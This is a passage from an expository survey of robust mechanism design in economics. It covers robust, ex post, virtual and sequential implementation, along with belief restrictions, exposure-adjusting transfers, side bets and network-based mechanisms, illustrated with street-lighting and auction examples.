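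This auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium whenever γ is at most 1. But with n ≥ 3 bidders, repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies leads to the efficient outcome only if γ is below 1/(n − 1). With three bidders and γ = ¾, Chung and Ely's argument implies that a bidder of type θᵢ might report anything between 0.4θᵢ and 0.4θᵢ + 0.6. A bidder of type 0.9 might therefore report 0.36 and lose to a bidder of type 0.1 who reports 0.64.

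Chung and Ely could not rule out a better indirect auction. They had good reason for caution, because in another problem they found that adding one message for each player made repeated deletion work where no direct mechanism could. For strict dominance, Bergemann and Morris's second theorem shows that adding messages cannot raise the limit above 1/(n − 1).

Their theorems do not apply to the ordinary auction, however, because its incentives are not strict. A losing bidder who changes their report and still loses is no worse off. Bergemann and Morris therefore add a small random allocation, which Morris describes as a second procedure. With probability 1 − ε, the seller runs the usual auction. With probability ε, the seller picks a bidder at random and gives them the good with a probability equal to their report r, at a price of ½r + γS′. In this second procedure, the chosen bidder's expected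 gain is

r(θᵢ + γS − ½r − γS′),

which is largest at r = θᵢ + γ(S − S′), the best reply from the lighting example. The same report is also optimal in the auction, because it wins exactly when the good is worth more to the bidder than the price. The misreports therefore shrink as they did before, and only the truth survives if γ is below 1/(n − 1). The price of strictness is that the good may go to the wrong bidder or to nobody, but the chance of this is at most ε.

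### Why private values close the gap

When γ = 0, the others' lies have no effect on a trader's best report. The contraction property holds because each agent's aggregator depends only on their own type. Strict ex post incentive compatibility is then enough for robust full implementation, so full implementation differs from partial implementation only in requiring strict incentives. With private values, strict ex post incentive compatibility means that truthful reporting is a strictly dominant strategy.

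A small change to the town's auction for the market stall can make honest bidding strictly optimal. In the auction's bad equilibrium, traders with values of 20 and 30, in thousands of euros, bid 40 and 0. Suppose that once in every hundred auctions, the town instead picks one of the two traders at random and uses their bid as the percentage chance that they get the stall, at half the price they bid. If the second trader bids 30 honestly and is picked, they have a 30 percent chance of gaining 15,000 euros, or 4,500 on average. Each trader is picked in only one of every 200 auctions, so bidding 30 instead of 0 is worth 22.50 euros on average. This is enough to remove the bad equilibrium, because every trader now does strictly better by telling the truth, whatever the rival bids.

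Without such a device, many dominant-strategy mechanisms fail. Adachi (2014) proves in *Robust and secure implementation* that, with private values, robust full implementation is equivalent to *secure implementation*, which requires a single mechanism to implement f both in dominant strategies and in Nash equilibrium. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato introduced the idea in *Secure implementation* (2007) and found that a designer who can use payments can often achieve it while maximizing total surplus if the good is continuous, like street lighting. If the decision is discrete, such as whether to build a bridge, no securely implementable rule maximizes the surplus. Someone who slightly misstates their value for lighting always changes the quantity and ends up worse off, whereas a small misstatement about the bridge usually changes nothing and so leaves them no worse off.

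### Letting agents move in turn

In all these mechanisms, the agents send their messages simultaneously. *Robust virtual implementation under common strong belief in rationality* (Müller, 2016) shows that having agents move in turn can help a great deal if they use *forward induction*. This means that when a player makes a surprising move, the other agents treat it as a rational player's deliberate choice if any rational plan could explain it, and draw conclusions about that player's type.

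*Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Catonini, 2026) gives an example with three agents, each of type 0 or 1, and γ = ⅔, above the limit of ½. The planner wants to give a good to one of the type-1 agents, chosen with equal probability, and to charge each type-1 agent 90 percent of what their chance of getting it is worth. A lone type-1 agent would pay 0.9, two would pay 0.75 each, and three would pay 0.7 each.

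The agents report publicly, one after another. If the first reports 1, the second can also send an extra message, which buys a 2 percent chance of the good at a discount. Battigalli and Catonini's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If someone has already reported 1, a third agent of type 0 reports 0, because even with two partners of type 1, the chance of winning is not worth the payment.
2. After the first agent reports 1, a second agent of type 1 may suspect a lie. An even chance of the good might then be worth only 0.5, against a payment of 0.75. But the extra message costs 0.015, or 0.03 if the third agent reports 1, and is worth at least 0.02 or 0.033 respectively. So this agent never reports 0.
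3. A first agent of type 0 therefore gains nothing by claiming to be type 1. If the second agent is of type 1, the payment is too high. If the second agent reports 0, they must be of type 0, and the good is worth too little.
4. When the first agent reports 1, the others now conclude that it is true. Agents of type 1 are then willing to report 1 themselves, and nobody uses the extra message any more.

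A few more steps of the same kind leave only truthful reports. As in Whitmeyer's example, the extra message works by being available, but here it does so whatever the agents initially believe about one another's types.

That last claim was an open problem until Battigalli and Catonini proved it. In a simultaneous game, restricting agents' beliefs can only narrow down what they might do. With forward induction, it can also change how they interpret a surprise, and so lead them to plan new reactions. Battigalli and Catonini show that restrictions on initial beliefs about types may alter plans for events that never happen, but cannot add any new course of play. A sequential mechanism that works with no restrictions on these beliefs therefore works on every type space.

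The gain from sequential mechanisms depends entirely on how agents react to surprises. If the designer assumes only that agents believe in one another's rationality at the start, these mechanisms can implement only constant rules when the level of interdependence, γ, exceeds 1/(I − 1). Even with forward induction, common interests remain an obstacle. Müller's earlier paper *Robust Virtual Implementation in Multi-Stage Mechanisms* examines an auction with up to three agents and two types each, and finds that sequential mechanisms can tell all types apart at every level of interdependence except γ = 1.

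## Weaker requirements: fewer equilibria, a common prior, approximate outcomes

With three traders and γ = ¾, no mechanism robustly fully implements the efficient rule for street lighting, because some beliefs support an equilibrium in which everyone reports ½. The designer could ignore some equilibria, rule out some beliefs, or accept outcomes that only approximate the desired ones. The designer could also keep the requirement and let the agents move in turn.

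### Counting only ex post equilibria

*Ex post implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2008) requires that a mechanism have an ex post equilibrium and that every ex post equilibrium produce the outcomes f specifies. A bad Bayesian equilibrium no longer disqualifies the mechanism unless it remains an equilibrium when the agents learn one another's types.

In the lighting example, this removes the limit on γ. If the other traders all have type 0, they can't understate their types, so a trader's best report is at most the true type. If they all have type 1, they can't overstate, so the best report is at least the true type. In an ex post equilibrium, the same report has to be a best reply in both cases, so it must be the truth. Everyone reporting ½ is not an ex post equilibrium, because a trader of type 0.2 who learned that the others both had type 0 would want to report 0.

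The general condition is *ex post monotonicity*. It uses the same deceptions α as Bayesian monotonicity. For every α that leads to a wrong outcome at some profile, there must be an agent i, a profile θ and an outcome y such that

uᵢ(y, θ) > uᵢ(f(α(θ)), θ)

and, for every payoff type θᵢ′ of the same agent,

uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, α₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), (θᵢ′, α₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ))) ≥ uᵢ(y, (θᵢ′, α₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ))).

Together with ex post incentive compatibility, this condition is necessary, and in economic environments it is also sufficient.

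It is much weaker than the contraction property because the designer needs an objection at only one true profile, and the objector knows which profile it is. Suppose all three traders have type 0 but report ½. Each pays 1.25 for worthless lighting, so any of them would prefer the outcome for a report of 0, which costs nothing. But if the others' types really were ½, no type of that trader would prefer this outcome to the one from reporting honestly.

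Robust monotonicity requires an objection that works for every belief about the true types behind the reports. A trader of type 0 who thinks the others both have type 0.83 values a unit of lighting at 1.25. The planner infers the same value from three reports of ½, so the trader has no reason to object. Bergemann and Morris show that ex post monotonicity holds in every single-crossing environment with strict ex post incentives, however strong the interdependence. They add that the direct mechanism often suffices.

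Ex post monotonicity neither implies Maskin monotonicity nor follows from it. Under ex post monotonicity, the designer has fewer lies to rule out because each agent's lie can depend only on that agent's own type, but the objection must be unattractive to every type of the objector. An auction with interdependent values satisfies only ex post monotonicity, while a Pareto correspondence that Bergemann and Morris describe satisfies only Maskin monotonicity.

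In the auction, interdependence can even help the designer. Suppose three bidders have types between 0 and 1. The first always claims to be type 1, and the others always claim to be type 0. The designer can let the second bidder object by buying the good for 1 + 1.5γ. If the other two bidders' reports were true, the good would be worth at most 1 + γ to the second bidder, whatever their own type, so they would not buy it. If all three bidders are really type 1, the good is worth 1 + 2γ and objecting is profitable. With private values, γ is zero, so the second bidder gains nothing by objecting.

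The result concerns what some mechanism can achieve, not what the usual generalized auction achieves. According to Chung and Ely (2019), that auction has a "vast multiplicity" of ex post equilibria, most of them inefficient.

This approach is weak because it ignores the other equilibria without giving agents a reason to avoid them. An agent with definite beliefs wants a best reply to those beliefs and has no reason to require that it also be a best reply to different ones. In the earlier mechanism where one agent could accuse the other of lying, every pure ex post equilibrium was good, yet agents with a common prior could produce the wrong outcome one time in ten.

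### Requiring a common prior

A designer might instead consider every Bayesian equilibrium but assume that the agents' beliefs come from some common prior, without knowing which. In *The Role of the Common Prior in Robust Implementation*, Bergemann and Morris (2007) found that how much this assumption helps depends on how agents respond to one another's reports.

Let dᵢ be trader i's misreport, meaning the report minus the true type. Leaving aside reports at the ends of the range, the best reply in the lighting example becomes

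dᵢ = −γ·Eᵢ[sum of the others' misreports].

When γ is positive, a trader who expects the others to overstate will understate, so reports are *strategic substitutes*. When γ is negative, one trader's high type lowers the others' values. A trader who expects the others to overstate will then overstate too, so reports are *strategic complements*. The formula holds for negative γ if the planner supplies a fixed positive multiple of the sum of the reports and scales the payments to match.

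With complements, assuming a common prior does not change the limit on negative γ, which stays at −1/(I − 1). Let γ be −½, and suppose all three traders have type ½ and know this. If two of them overstate by 0.3, the third's best reply is to overstate by ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. Everyone reporting 0.8 is therefore an equilibrium, and no trader holds a mistaken belief. In general, the largest overstatements that survive deletion are best replies to one another, so traders can make them even when they agree about everything.

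With substitutes, the traders have to disagree to sustain large lies. A trader overstates only if they expect the others to understate, but the others understate only if they expect overstatement. If everybody's expectations are consistent, most of these misreports cancel out. To prove this, multiply the best-reply equation by dᵢ, average over the common prior and add up over the traders. The result is

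(1 − γ)·E[sum of dᵢ²] + γ·E[(sum of dᵢ)²] = 0.

(If some reports are at the ends of the range, the left side is at most zero.) When γ is at least 0 and below 1, neither term can be negative, so every misreport must be zero. The averaging step needs a common prior because, without one, each trader's expectations would average out under a different distribution.

The limit on positive γ therefore rises from 1/(I − 1) to 1. With three traders it rises from ½ to 1, and with eleven from 0.1 to 1, while with two it was already 1. In the three-trader lighting mechanism, a common prior rules out every bad equilibrium at γ = ¾, but some survive at γ = 1. For example, if all three types are known to be ½, one trader can overstate by 0.2 while another understates by 0.2. Both reports are best replies, and the planner provides the right quantity of lighting but charges the wrong payments.

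Rationalizability identifies the messages that agents can send in equilibrium when all beliefs are allowed. When beliefs must have a common prior, a form of *correlated equilibrium* identifies these messages instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random device recommends messages to the agents, and they want to follow the recommendations. Bergemann and Morris relate both concepts to ex post equilibrium in *Belief Free Incomplete Information Games*.

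### Accepting approximate outcomes

A function f is *robustly virtually implementable* if, for every ε > 0, some finite mechanism brings the outcome within ε of f whenever agents send rationalizable messages. Abreu and Matsushima showed in 1992 that when beliefs are fixed, full virtual implementation requires only incentive compatibility and a measurability condition that nearly every prior satisfies. Bergemann and Morris found that when agents may hold any beliefs, the corresponding measurability condition is a serious restriction.

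Two payoff types of an agent are *strategically distinguishable* if, in some finite mechanism, no message is rationalizable for both. The function f is *robustly measurable* if it assigns the same outcome to an agent's indistinguishable types, whatever the other agents' types. Bergemann and Morris prove that f is robustly virtually implementable only if it is ex post incentive compatible and robustly measurable. These conditions are also sufficient if the designer can always reward one agent without benefiting the other agents.

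Approximate implementation still requires both conditions. If two types are indistinguishable, then in every mechanism both might send the same message and so get the same outcome. This outcome must be within ε of what f prescribes for each type, so the two prescriptions differ by at most 2ε. Because this holds for every ε, they must be equal. A lie that is profitable under f would also be profitable under a close enough approximation.

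An outsider can try to distinguish traders' types by what each trader is willing to pay for a good worth θᵢ + γ·(sum of the others' types). With three traders and γ = ¼, the others' types add between 0 and 0.5 to the value, so a trader willing to pay 0.8 could have any type from 0.3 to 0.8, depending on their beliefs. Once the outsider has narrowed the others' types to ranges of length 0.5, their contribution can vary by only 0.25, so the trader's own range shrinks to 0.25. Repeating this step eventually separates any two types.

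With γ = ¾, the others can add as much as 1.5 to an agent's willingness to pay, so a willingness to pay of 1.25 is compatible with every type from 0 to 1, and the outsider can't narrow the ranges at all. Two types are distinguishable if and only if γ is below 1/(I − 1), the same limit as before. Above that limit, a designer can't even approximate any function that responds to types. The argument depends on types having a known range. If a type could be any real number, the outsider could separate types only with private values.

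Bergemann and Morris turn this reasoning into a mechanism. In the first round, each agent picks a lottery from a menu. In the second, each agent guesses what the others picked and chooses another lottery, which counts only if the guess is right. In the third, each agent guesses the others' choices in the first two rounds, and so on. The agents submit their choices for all rounds at once, and each round counts with a much smaller probability than the one before, so nobody distorts an early choice to gain from a later one. The designer then asks each agent to report their type many times, with small rewards for consistency, as Abreu and Matsushima did.

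For comparison, suppose everyone believes that the others' types are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The other two types add γ to the good's value on average, so a trader of type θᵢ is willing to pay θᵢ + γ. A single choice from the first menu reveals the type at any γ. Fixed beliefs make full implementation look easy because the designer can infer payoff types from preferences. But this can fail even with fixed beliefs. In an economic example by Roberto Serrano and Rajiv Vohra, types have identical preferences and measurability rules out every interesting function.

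Approximation still helps a little when beliefs are unrestricted. Ex post incentives no longer have to be strict, which allows the ordinary auction rule when γ is below the limit. In single-crossing environments with an aggregator, robust measurability is equivalent to the contraction property and to robust monotonicity. Bergemann and Morris report that outside these environments, neither robust measurability nor robust monotonicity implies the other. So a designer can only approximate some functions, and can implement others exactly but only with badly behaved mechanisms such as integer games.

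They also show that repeatedly deleting *weakly* dominated messages would not raise the limit. At or above 1/(I − 1), no finite mechanism can implement a non-constant function this way, even approximately. This answers the question Chung and Ely left open about indirect auctions.

Approximation also protects against errors in the model of preferences. Suppose there are three traders, and the planner sets the lighting payments for γ = 0.25 when the true γ is 0.26. The error shifts each trader's best reply by at most 0.02, and the traders' reactions to one another can at most double this, so nobody misreports by more than 0.04. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris (2010), in *The Robustness of Robust Implementation*, show that robust implementation of approximate outcomes survives small changes in the environment. Exact ex post implementation does not survive them, because in generic environments only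 trivial functions satisfy its incentive constraints.

### Restricting beliefs as well

Approximation works well with fixed beliefs and poorly with unrestricted ones, so partial knowledge of beliefs might be enough. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, assume that the designer knows which beliefs about others' payoff types each agent might hold, but they don't restrict beliefs about beliefs. They find that with at least three alternatives, any incentive compatible function is generically robustly virtually implementable.

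The number of alternatives matters because a person's choices between lotteries over only two alternatives reveal only which one they prefer, if either. With three or more, preferences can differ in many more ways, so two payoff types with different beliefs will rarely have exactly the same preferences. Artemov and colleagues work with a finite list of possible beliefs for each agent, so where preferences do coincide, a small change in the list is enough to make them differ.

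Coincidences are harder to avoid when beliefs fill a continuous range. In the example above, a trader of type 0.50 who is slightly optimistic about the others can value the good exactly as much as a trader of type 0.51 who is slightly less optimistic. Bergemann and Morris work out what happens if the designer knows that every belief gives weight 1 − δ to the uniform distribution and weight δ to anything at all. Only the unknown part can blur the differences between types, so γδ takes the place of γ, and all types are distinguishable if

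γδ < 1/(I − 1).

With three traders and γ = ¾, δ must be below two thirds. The designer therefore needs to know only that each trader puts slightly more than a third of the weight on the uniform distribution. When γδ is above the limit, again only constant functions can be implemented.

### Letting agents see one another move

In all of these mechanisms, agents must guess what the others are doing. Bergemann and Morris point out that when interdependence is strong, a simultaneous auction has several rationalizable outcomes even if the bidders know one another's types. The lighting example has the same problem. If three traders all have type ½ and know it, and γ = ¾, a trader who expects the others to report 0 will report 1, and one who expects them to report 1 will report 0, so no report is ever eliminated.

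Having people move one at a time, in public, can remove this doubt. In the earlier example, two partners each reported 7, so their shop ordered 14 crates when customers wanted only 10. If both partners know what customers want and the first publicly reports 7, the second reports 3 and the shop orders 10.

Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Ascending Auction for Interdependent Values*, apply this idea to an auction in which bidders see one another drop out. If the bidders know one another's types, backward induction leaves only the almost efficient outcome, even when the simultaneous version has several rationalizable outcomes. This result requires exact knowledge of types, and sequential mechanisms are especially sensitive to that assumption.

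If the second partner does not know how many crates the first partner's customers want, a report of 7 could be honest or exaggerated, and the sequence helps only if the second partner can learn something from the report. What agents learn depends on how they explain unexpected moves. Suppose there are three traders, γ = ¾, and the designer publicly offers the first trader a unit of a good at a price of 2. The other traders' types add at most 1.5 to its value, so no rational trader with a type below 0.5 would buy. The second trader was certain that the first had type 0.2, but now sees the first trader buy.

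The weakest assumption is that agents believe in one another's rationality only at the start. The second trader may then decide that the first is irrational and keep believing that the type is 0.2. Müller showed that under this assumption, having agents move in turn does not help the designer once interdependence exceeds the usual limit.

*Incomplete Information and Robustness in Strategic Environments*, Antonio Penta's doctoral thesis, assumes somewhat more. Its agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule where they can, and expect rational behaviour in the rest of the game even after a surprise. But they may still dismiss the surprise itself as a mistake, so the second trader can keep the old belief about the first trader's type. Penta studies problems where agents receive information over time and the designer makes decisions along the way. Ex post incentive compatibility is still necessary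 and sufficient for partial implementation under all beliefs. For full implementation with single-crossing preferences, strict ex post incentives and a version of the contraction property are sufficient, so a limit on interdependence reappears.

Forward induction, the assumption in Müller's more positive results, restricts beliefs the most. The second trader must treat the purchase as a rational choice and therefore conclude that the first trader's type is at least 0.5. The designer has thus changed the second trader's belief without knowing what it was. A simultaneous mechanism can't do this because nobody sees the purchase before reporting.

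Even a small chance of error can change the conclusion. Suppose the second trader gives 99 percent probability to type 0.2 and 1 percent to types that would certainly buy. Suppose also that the second trader thinks a trader of type 0.2 buys by mistake 5 percent of the time. After seeing the purchase, the second trader should still give type 0.2 a probability of about 83 percent.

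## Using limited knowledge of beliefs to remove bad equilibria

A planner rarely knows all of traders' beliefs but may know some feature of them, such as the average type they expect to meet. In *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, Ollár and Penta (2017) show how to use one such fact to design payments, so that truth-telling can become the only rationalizable behaviour even when interdependence exceeds the limit of 1/(I − 1).

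### Deleting messages when some beliefs are impossible

For each payoff type θᵢ, let Bᵢ(θᵢ) be the set of beliefs about the others' payoff types that the designer thinks this type could hold. The deletion procedure works as before, except that a belief λ can justify a message for θᵢ only if the belief about θ₋ᵢ that λ implies is in Bᵢ(θᵢ).

Battigalli and Siniscalchi introduced this concept in 2003 under the name Δ-rationalizability. The extra condition restricts agents' beliefs about types but still lets them expect any surviving behaviour from those types. We get Bergemann and Morris's procedure if Bᵢ(θᵢ) contains every belief, and the classical case of known beliefs if it contains only one. In general, the surviving messages are the ones agents send in some Bayesian equilibrium on some type space that respects the restrictions.

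In the street-lighting example with three traders and γ = ¾, suppose it is common knowledge that every trader, whatever their own type, expects the others' types to sum to 1. This rules out the beliefs behind the equilibrium in which everyone reports ½, because a trader of type 0 would have to expect a sum of 1.67. But other bad equilibria survive under the original payments, so the planner has to change the payments too. The restriction still allows a trader of type ½ to be certain that the other two also have type ½. That trader's best report is 1 if the others report 0, and 0 if they report 1, so the procedure never deletes any of this type's reports.

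### Paying traders for their exposure

Under the original transfers, a trader who reports r pays 2.5·(½r² + γrS′), where S′ is the sum of the others' reports. The term γrS′ exposes the trader to the others' lies, because it makes the trader's best report depend on S′. Ollár and Penta's new transfer to each trader is

original transfer + compensation for exposure − expected compensation.

The compensation here is 2.5·γ·rS′, which refunds the part of the payment that depends on the others' reports. By itself, it would tempt traders to overstate their types to get a larger refund. The planner therefore charges each trader the refund they would expect if the others were honest, which is 2.5·γ·r. The net adjustment is

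2.5·γ·r·(S′ − 1).

An honest trader of type 0.6 receives an extra 0.45 if the others' reports sum to 1.4 and pays an extra 0.45 if they sum to 0.6. The trader's total payment is now 2.5·(½r² + γr), whatever the others report. If E[S] is the sum of the others' true types that the trader expects, the best report is

r = θᵢ + γ(E[S] − 1),

or the nearest endpoint if this lies outside the range from 0 to 1. When E[S] = 1, truth is the only best reply whatever the others report, and the first round of deletion removes every lie. The traders do not even need to know what the others expect.

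The expected sum can also vary with a trader's own type. Ollár and Penta call a fact of the form E[Gᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ] = fᵢ(θᵢ) a *moment condition*, where Gᵢ could be the sum or average of the others' types, or the difference between two of them. The planner adds r·Gᵢ(m₋ᵢ) to the original transfer and subtracts the integral of fᵢ from 0 to r. If a trader of type θᵢ expects the others' types to sum to ½ + θᵢ, for example, the matching adjustment again makes truth the only best reply, and any given lie costs the trader 1.75 times as much as it did when the expected sum was always 1.

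The method fails if expectations fall too steeply as a trader's own type rises. Under the beliefs behind the equilibrium where everyone reports ½, the expected sum falls by 4/3 for each unit of the trader's own type, so all types value lighting equally. Every finite mechanism then has a pooling equilibrium, whatever payments it uses. In their 2014 working version, Ollár and Penta prove that if types have a common prior and are either independent or affiliated, full implementation is possible in a class of environments that includes the lighting example. Types are affiliated, roughly, when a high type for one trader makes high types more likely for the others.

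### The price of the adjustment

Now suppose a trader expects the others' types to sum to 1.2. The trader's best report is θᵢ + 0.75 × 0.2, which overstates the true type by 0.15, even if the trader is certain the others are honest. The mechanism is therefore no longer ex post incentive compatible. Since overstating is the trader's only best reply, the mechanism has no good equilibrium under such beliefs. The original transfers always had one, although they had bad ones too.

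A different payment formula would not avoid this tradeoff. Ollár and Penta prove that, when payments vary smoothly, ex post incentive compatibility determines how each agent's payment must vary with their own report. The designer can still add amounts that depend only on the others' reports, but these leave every best reply unchanged. So if the original transfers have bad equilibria, every other ex post incentive compatible direct mechanism with smooth payments has them too. Protection against wrong beliefs therefore conflicts with protection against bad equilibria whenever γ is at or above the limit. Below it, the original transfers provide both.

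The planner can choose a point between the two by paying only a share of the adjustment. The table shows what happens at γ = ¾ if traders may expect any sum between 0.8 and 1.2.

| Share of the adjustment paid | Largest misreport if the others are honest | Largest misreport that survives deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Three quarters | 0.113 | 0.18 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.15 |

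A trader who expects the others to be honest misreports less with half the adjustment than with the full adjustment. But with half, traders still react to one another's lies, and these reactions can multiply a small error about the mean. In this example, the full adjustment keeps reports closest to the truth in the worst case, even though it does the most damage to the truthful equilibrium.

Small mistakes about the mean have proportionately small effects. If all three traders have type 0 but expect a sum of 1.2, each reports 0.15, and the planner spends 0.63 on 1.125 units of worthless lighting, compared with 7.03 in the equilibrium where everyone reports ½.

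Ollár and Penta suggest estimating moments from data on how a mechanism has performed, such as a regression of one participant's type on another's. But past reports are a reliable guide to types only if people reported honestly. In the equilibrium where everyone reports ½, for example, any two traders' reports sum to 1 whatever their types. The planner also needs to know what the traders expect, which may differ from the true average.

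### Identical but unknown distributions

A designer may not know the average type but still think that agents regard one another as alike. *A Network Solution to Robust Implementation* (Ollár and Penta, 2023) assumes it is common knowledge that each agent believes the others' types all have the same distribution. The designer does not know this distribution, and agents may disagree about it.

The designer can then use the fact that each agent expects any two others to have the same type on average. If the designer adds a multiple of r·(mⱼ − mₖ) to agent i's transfer, the extra amount averages zero when j and k are honest, whatever the shared distribution. This shifts agent i's exposure from one of them to the other without changing the total. Reducing the total would require a payment based on the level of the others' reports, and the designer could not subtract its expected value without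 knowing the mean.

Ollár and Penta treat this as a network design problem. The agents are the nodes, and the weight on the arrow from j to i is how strongly j's report affects i's best reply. The total weight on the arrows into each node is fixed, and the designer redistributes it among them to make misreports shrink as fast as possible. As in Bergemann and Morris's test, misreports shrink to zero if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute weights is below 1.

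In one example, a city with three neighbourhoods provides public amenities, and an agent's type measures how extroverted they are. Each agent's valuation rises with the type of one of the other two agents and falls with the type of the third.

| | Original transfers | Exposure split evenly | Exposure loaded on one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's exposure to agents 2 and 3 | 0.9 and −0.5 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0 |
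| Agent 2's exposure to agents 1 and 3 | 1.2 and −0.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0 |
| Agent 3's exposure to agents 1 and 2 | −0.8 and 1.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1.79 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Under the original transfers, every report is rationalizable. Both rearrangements make truthful reports the only rationalizable ones, because the positive and negative weights partly cancel when the designer can combine them.

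The loaded version is the best possible. It makes the agent with the smallest total exposure react only to the agent with the second smallest, and makes everyone else react only to the agent with the smallest. Misreports can then feed back only between these two agents, and every two rounds of deletion multiply them by the product of the two agents' total exposures, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 here. Full implementation is possible if and only if this product is below 1 in absolute value, however many other agents there are and however interdependent their values.

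One agent with private values is therefore enough. Suppose trader 1's value depends only on their own type, while traders 2 and 3 give a weight of 1.5 to each of the others' types. Under the original transfers, traders 2 and 3 can each have a reason to lie if the other lies. After the rearrangement, both react only to trader 1. Trader 1 has no reason to lie, so the first round of deletion leaves them with only truthful reports, and the second round does the same for traders 2 and 3.

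In the lighting example with equal weights of ¾, rearranging does not help, because every trader's total exposure is 1.5 and there are no negative weights to offset it. In *Efficient Full Implementation via Transfers*, Ollár and Penta (2022) study cases like this, where all agents have the same total, under the weaker assumption that the others' types have equal means. Full implementation is then possible only if the total is below 1 in absolute value. With equal positive weights, this means each weight must be below 1/(I − 1), the same limit as before.

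They also find that splitting the exposure evenly is safest if some agents may make mistakes. Suppose three agents each have a total exposure of 0.8, and one of them may miss their best report by 0.05. If the designer loads everyone's exposure on that agent, the agents' reactions to one another can increase that agent's misreport to 0.139, compared with at most 0.107 under an even split. But when total exposures differ, loading removes lies in the fewest rounds, so it works better for agents who reason only a few steps ahead.

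Knowing that distributions are identical can also make partial implementation easier. Suppose each type lies between −1 and 1, a unit of the good is worth θᵢ(1 + θⱼ − θₖ) to agent i, and the planner wants to provide a quantity equal to the sum of the types. If θⱼ = −1 and θₖ = 1, a higher type of agent i values the good less, so the rule is not ex post incentive compatible. But an agent who thinks θⱼ and θₖ have the same distribution expects their difference to be zero, and the original transfer formula then makes it a best reply to report truthfully when the others do. Ollár and Penta prove that the transfers given by the original formula partially implement a rule under this assumption about beliefs whenever any transfers do.

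### Bets on one another's reports

Bets can eliminate every bad equilibrium when values are private, types are independent and the designer knows the whole distribution of types. Whitmeyer shows how to do this for any direct mechanism with finitely many types in which honesty is a strict Bayesian equilibrium. A designer with full control over payments can adjust them so that honesty becomes the only equilibrium, without changing the decision rule or any agent's expected payment under honesty.

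Suppose managers A and B each independently have low or high costs with equal probability. A low-cost manager who claims high costs gains 1 if the other manager also claims high costs, but loses 3 if the other claims low costs. A high-cost manager always loses 1 by claiming low costs. Honest reporting by both managers is an equilibrium, but so is both always claiming high costs.

The managers now bet 1 with each other. A wins if their reports match, and B wins if they differ. If both are honest, the reports match half the time, so the bet is worth nothing on average. The table gives each manager's gain from reporting high costs instead of low.

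| | Colleague reports high | Colleague reports low |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost manager, no bet | 1 | −3 |
| High-cost manager, no bet | 1 | 1 |
| Low-cost A, with the bet | 3 | −5 |
| High-cost A, with the bet | 3 | −1 |
| Low-cost B, with the bet | −1 | −1 |
| High-cost B, with the bet | −1 | 3 |

1. A low-cost B does better by being honest, whatever A reports.
2. B therefore reports high costs at most half the time, so a low-cost A would lose at least 1 on average by lying.
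3. A now also reports high costs at most half the time, so honesty is better for a high-cost B.
4. With B always honest, a high-cost A gains 1 on average by being honest too.

In Whitmeyer's general construction, the designer pairs one agent's possible reports with another's. Each report in a pair gets a score, which is 1 if the agent sends it and 0 otherwise, minus the probability that an honest agent would send it. The designer adds the product of the two scores to one agent's payment and subtracts it from the other's. These payments work as bets, so if an agent's reports occur with the wrong frequencies, someone can profit from betting against them. The designer multiplies the bets by a large number K for one agent and by K² for the others. Once K is large enough, reports in any equilibrium must occur with nearly the same frequencies as honest ones, and the original mechanism's strict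 incentives then rule out any remaining lies.

The proof shows that some finite K is large enough, but it gives no formula for K. The bets average zero when agents report honestly, though any single payment may be very large. The designer scales the agents' bets differently, so the bets no longer cancel and the designer may have to cover the difference. The result also assumes that utility is linear in money, which rules out risk aversion, and that there is no limit on what agents can pay.

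Private values matter because the bets depend only on how often agents send each report, not on whether the right types send them. In Whitmeyer's example, two agents want either to tell the truth together or to lie together. When both types are equally likely, lying produces the same frequencies as honesty, so a bet on frequencies cannot detect it. With private values, other agents' reports affect an agent only through how often they occur, so the designer needs to correct only the frequencies.

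The bets also make honesty more sensitive to beliefs. Suppose a low-cost A thinks that B reports honestly and has high costs with probability 0.7. On average, A would lose 0.2 by lying without the bet but gain 0.6 by lying with it.

### When agents can see one another's types

A designer may instead know who has information about whom. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) considers a principal who wants to give a divisible good to the agent with the highest value, without using payments. Agents in a network know their own values and those of their neighbours. Each agent also benefits when someone else receives the good, and benefits more if that person's value is higher, whether or not they are neighbours. The whole good is worth vᵢ to agent i if i receives it and αᵢvⱼ if agent j receives it, with αᵢ between 0 and 1.

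Suppose αᵢ = ½ and vᵢ = 0.4. Agent i would rather give the good to someone with a value of 0.9, which is worth 0.45 to i, than keep it, but would rather keep it than give it to someone with a value of 0.6. The agents' interests therefore agree only partly with the principal's. Makihara proves that a mechanism can give the good to the right agent in every equilibrium, whatever the agents believe about values they cannot see, if and only if at least two agents are connected to everyone else.

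An agent who cannot see everyone may be convinced that some unseen agent has the highest value. Any message that gives the good to that agent, true or false, is then a best reply, so false messages can survive. Two agents who see everyone also see each other, which lets the principal compare their reports. When they disagree, the principal withholds just enough of the good to make the one with the lower value concede.

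One agent connected to everyone is enough if agents never rule out any of the others' values or messages. This assumption amounts to repeatedly deleting weakly dominated messages. It makes the result much more widely applicable because, as Makihara points out, many organisations have one member connected to everyone, perhaps a supervisor, but few have two. Every agent having at least one neighbour is enough for ex post incentive compatibility and the right outcome when agents are honest.

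If no two agents see everyone, the principal can look for the largest group that contains two members who see everyone in it, and give the good to the best agent in that group. Only people outside the group can be more deserving than the recipient. But if the principal wants to maximise the agents' total utility, full robustness requires every agent to see every other. Agents differ in how much they benefit from someone else's success, so the recipient who maximises total utility may not be the one the agents who miss out would choose.

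## Small doubts about what others know

Most of the mechanisms so far had to work for every belief, or for every belief that fits some known fact. A designer might instead have a complete model of the agents' beliefs and consider it nearly right. The mechanism then only has to work despite small errors in the model, but how demanding this is depends on which errors count as small.

### Receipts for receipts

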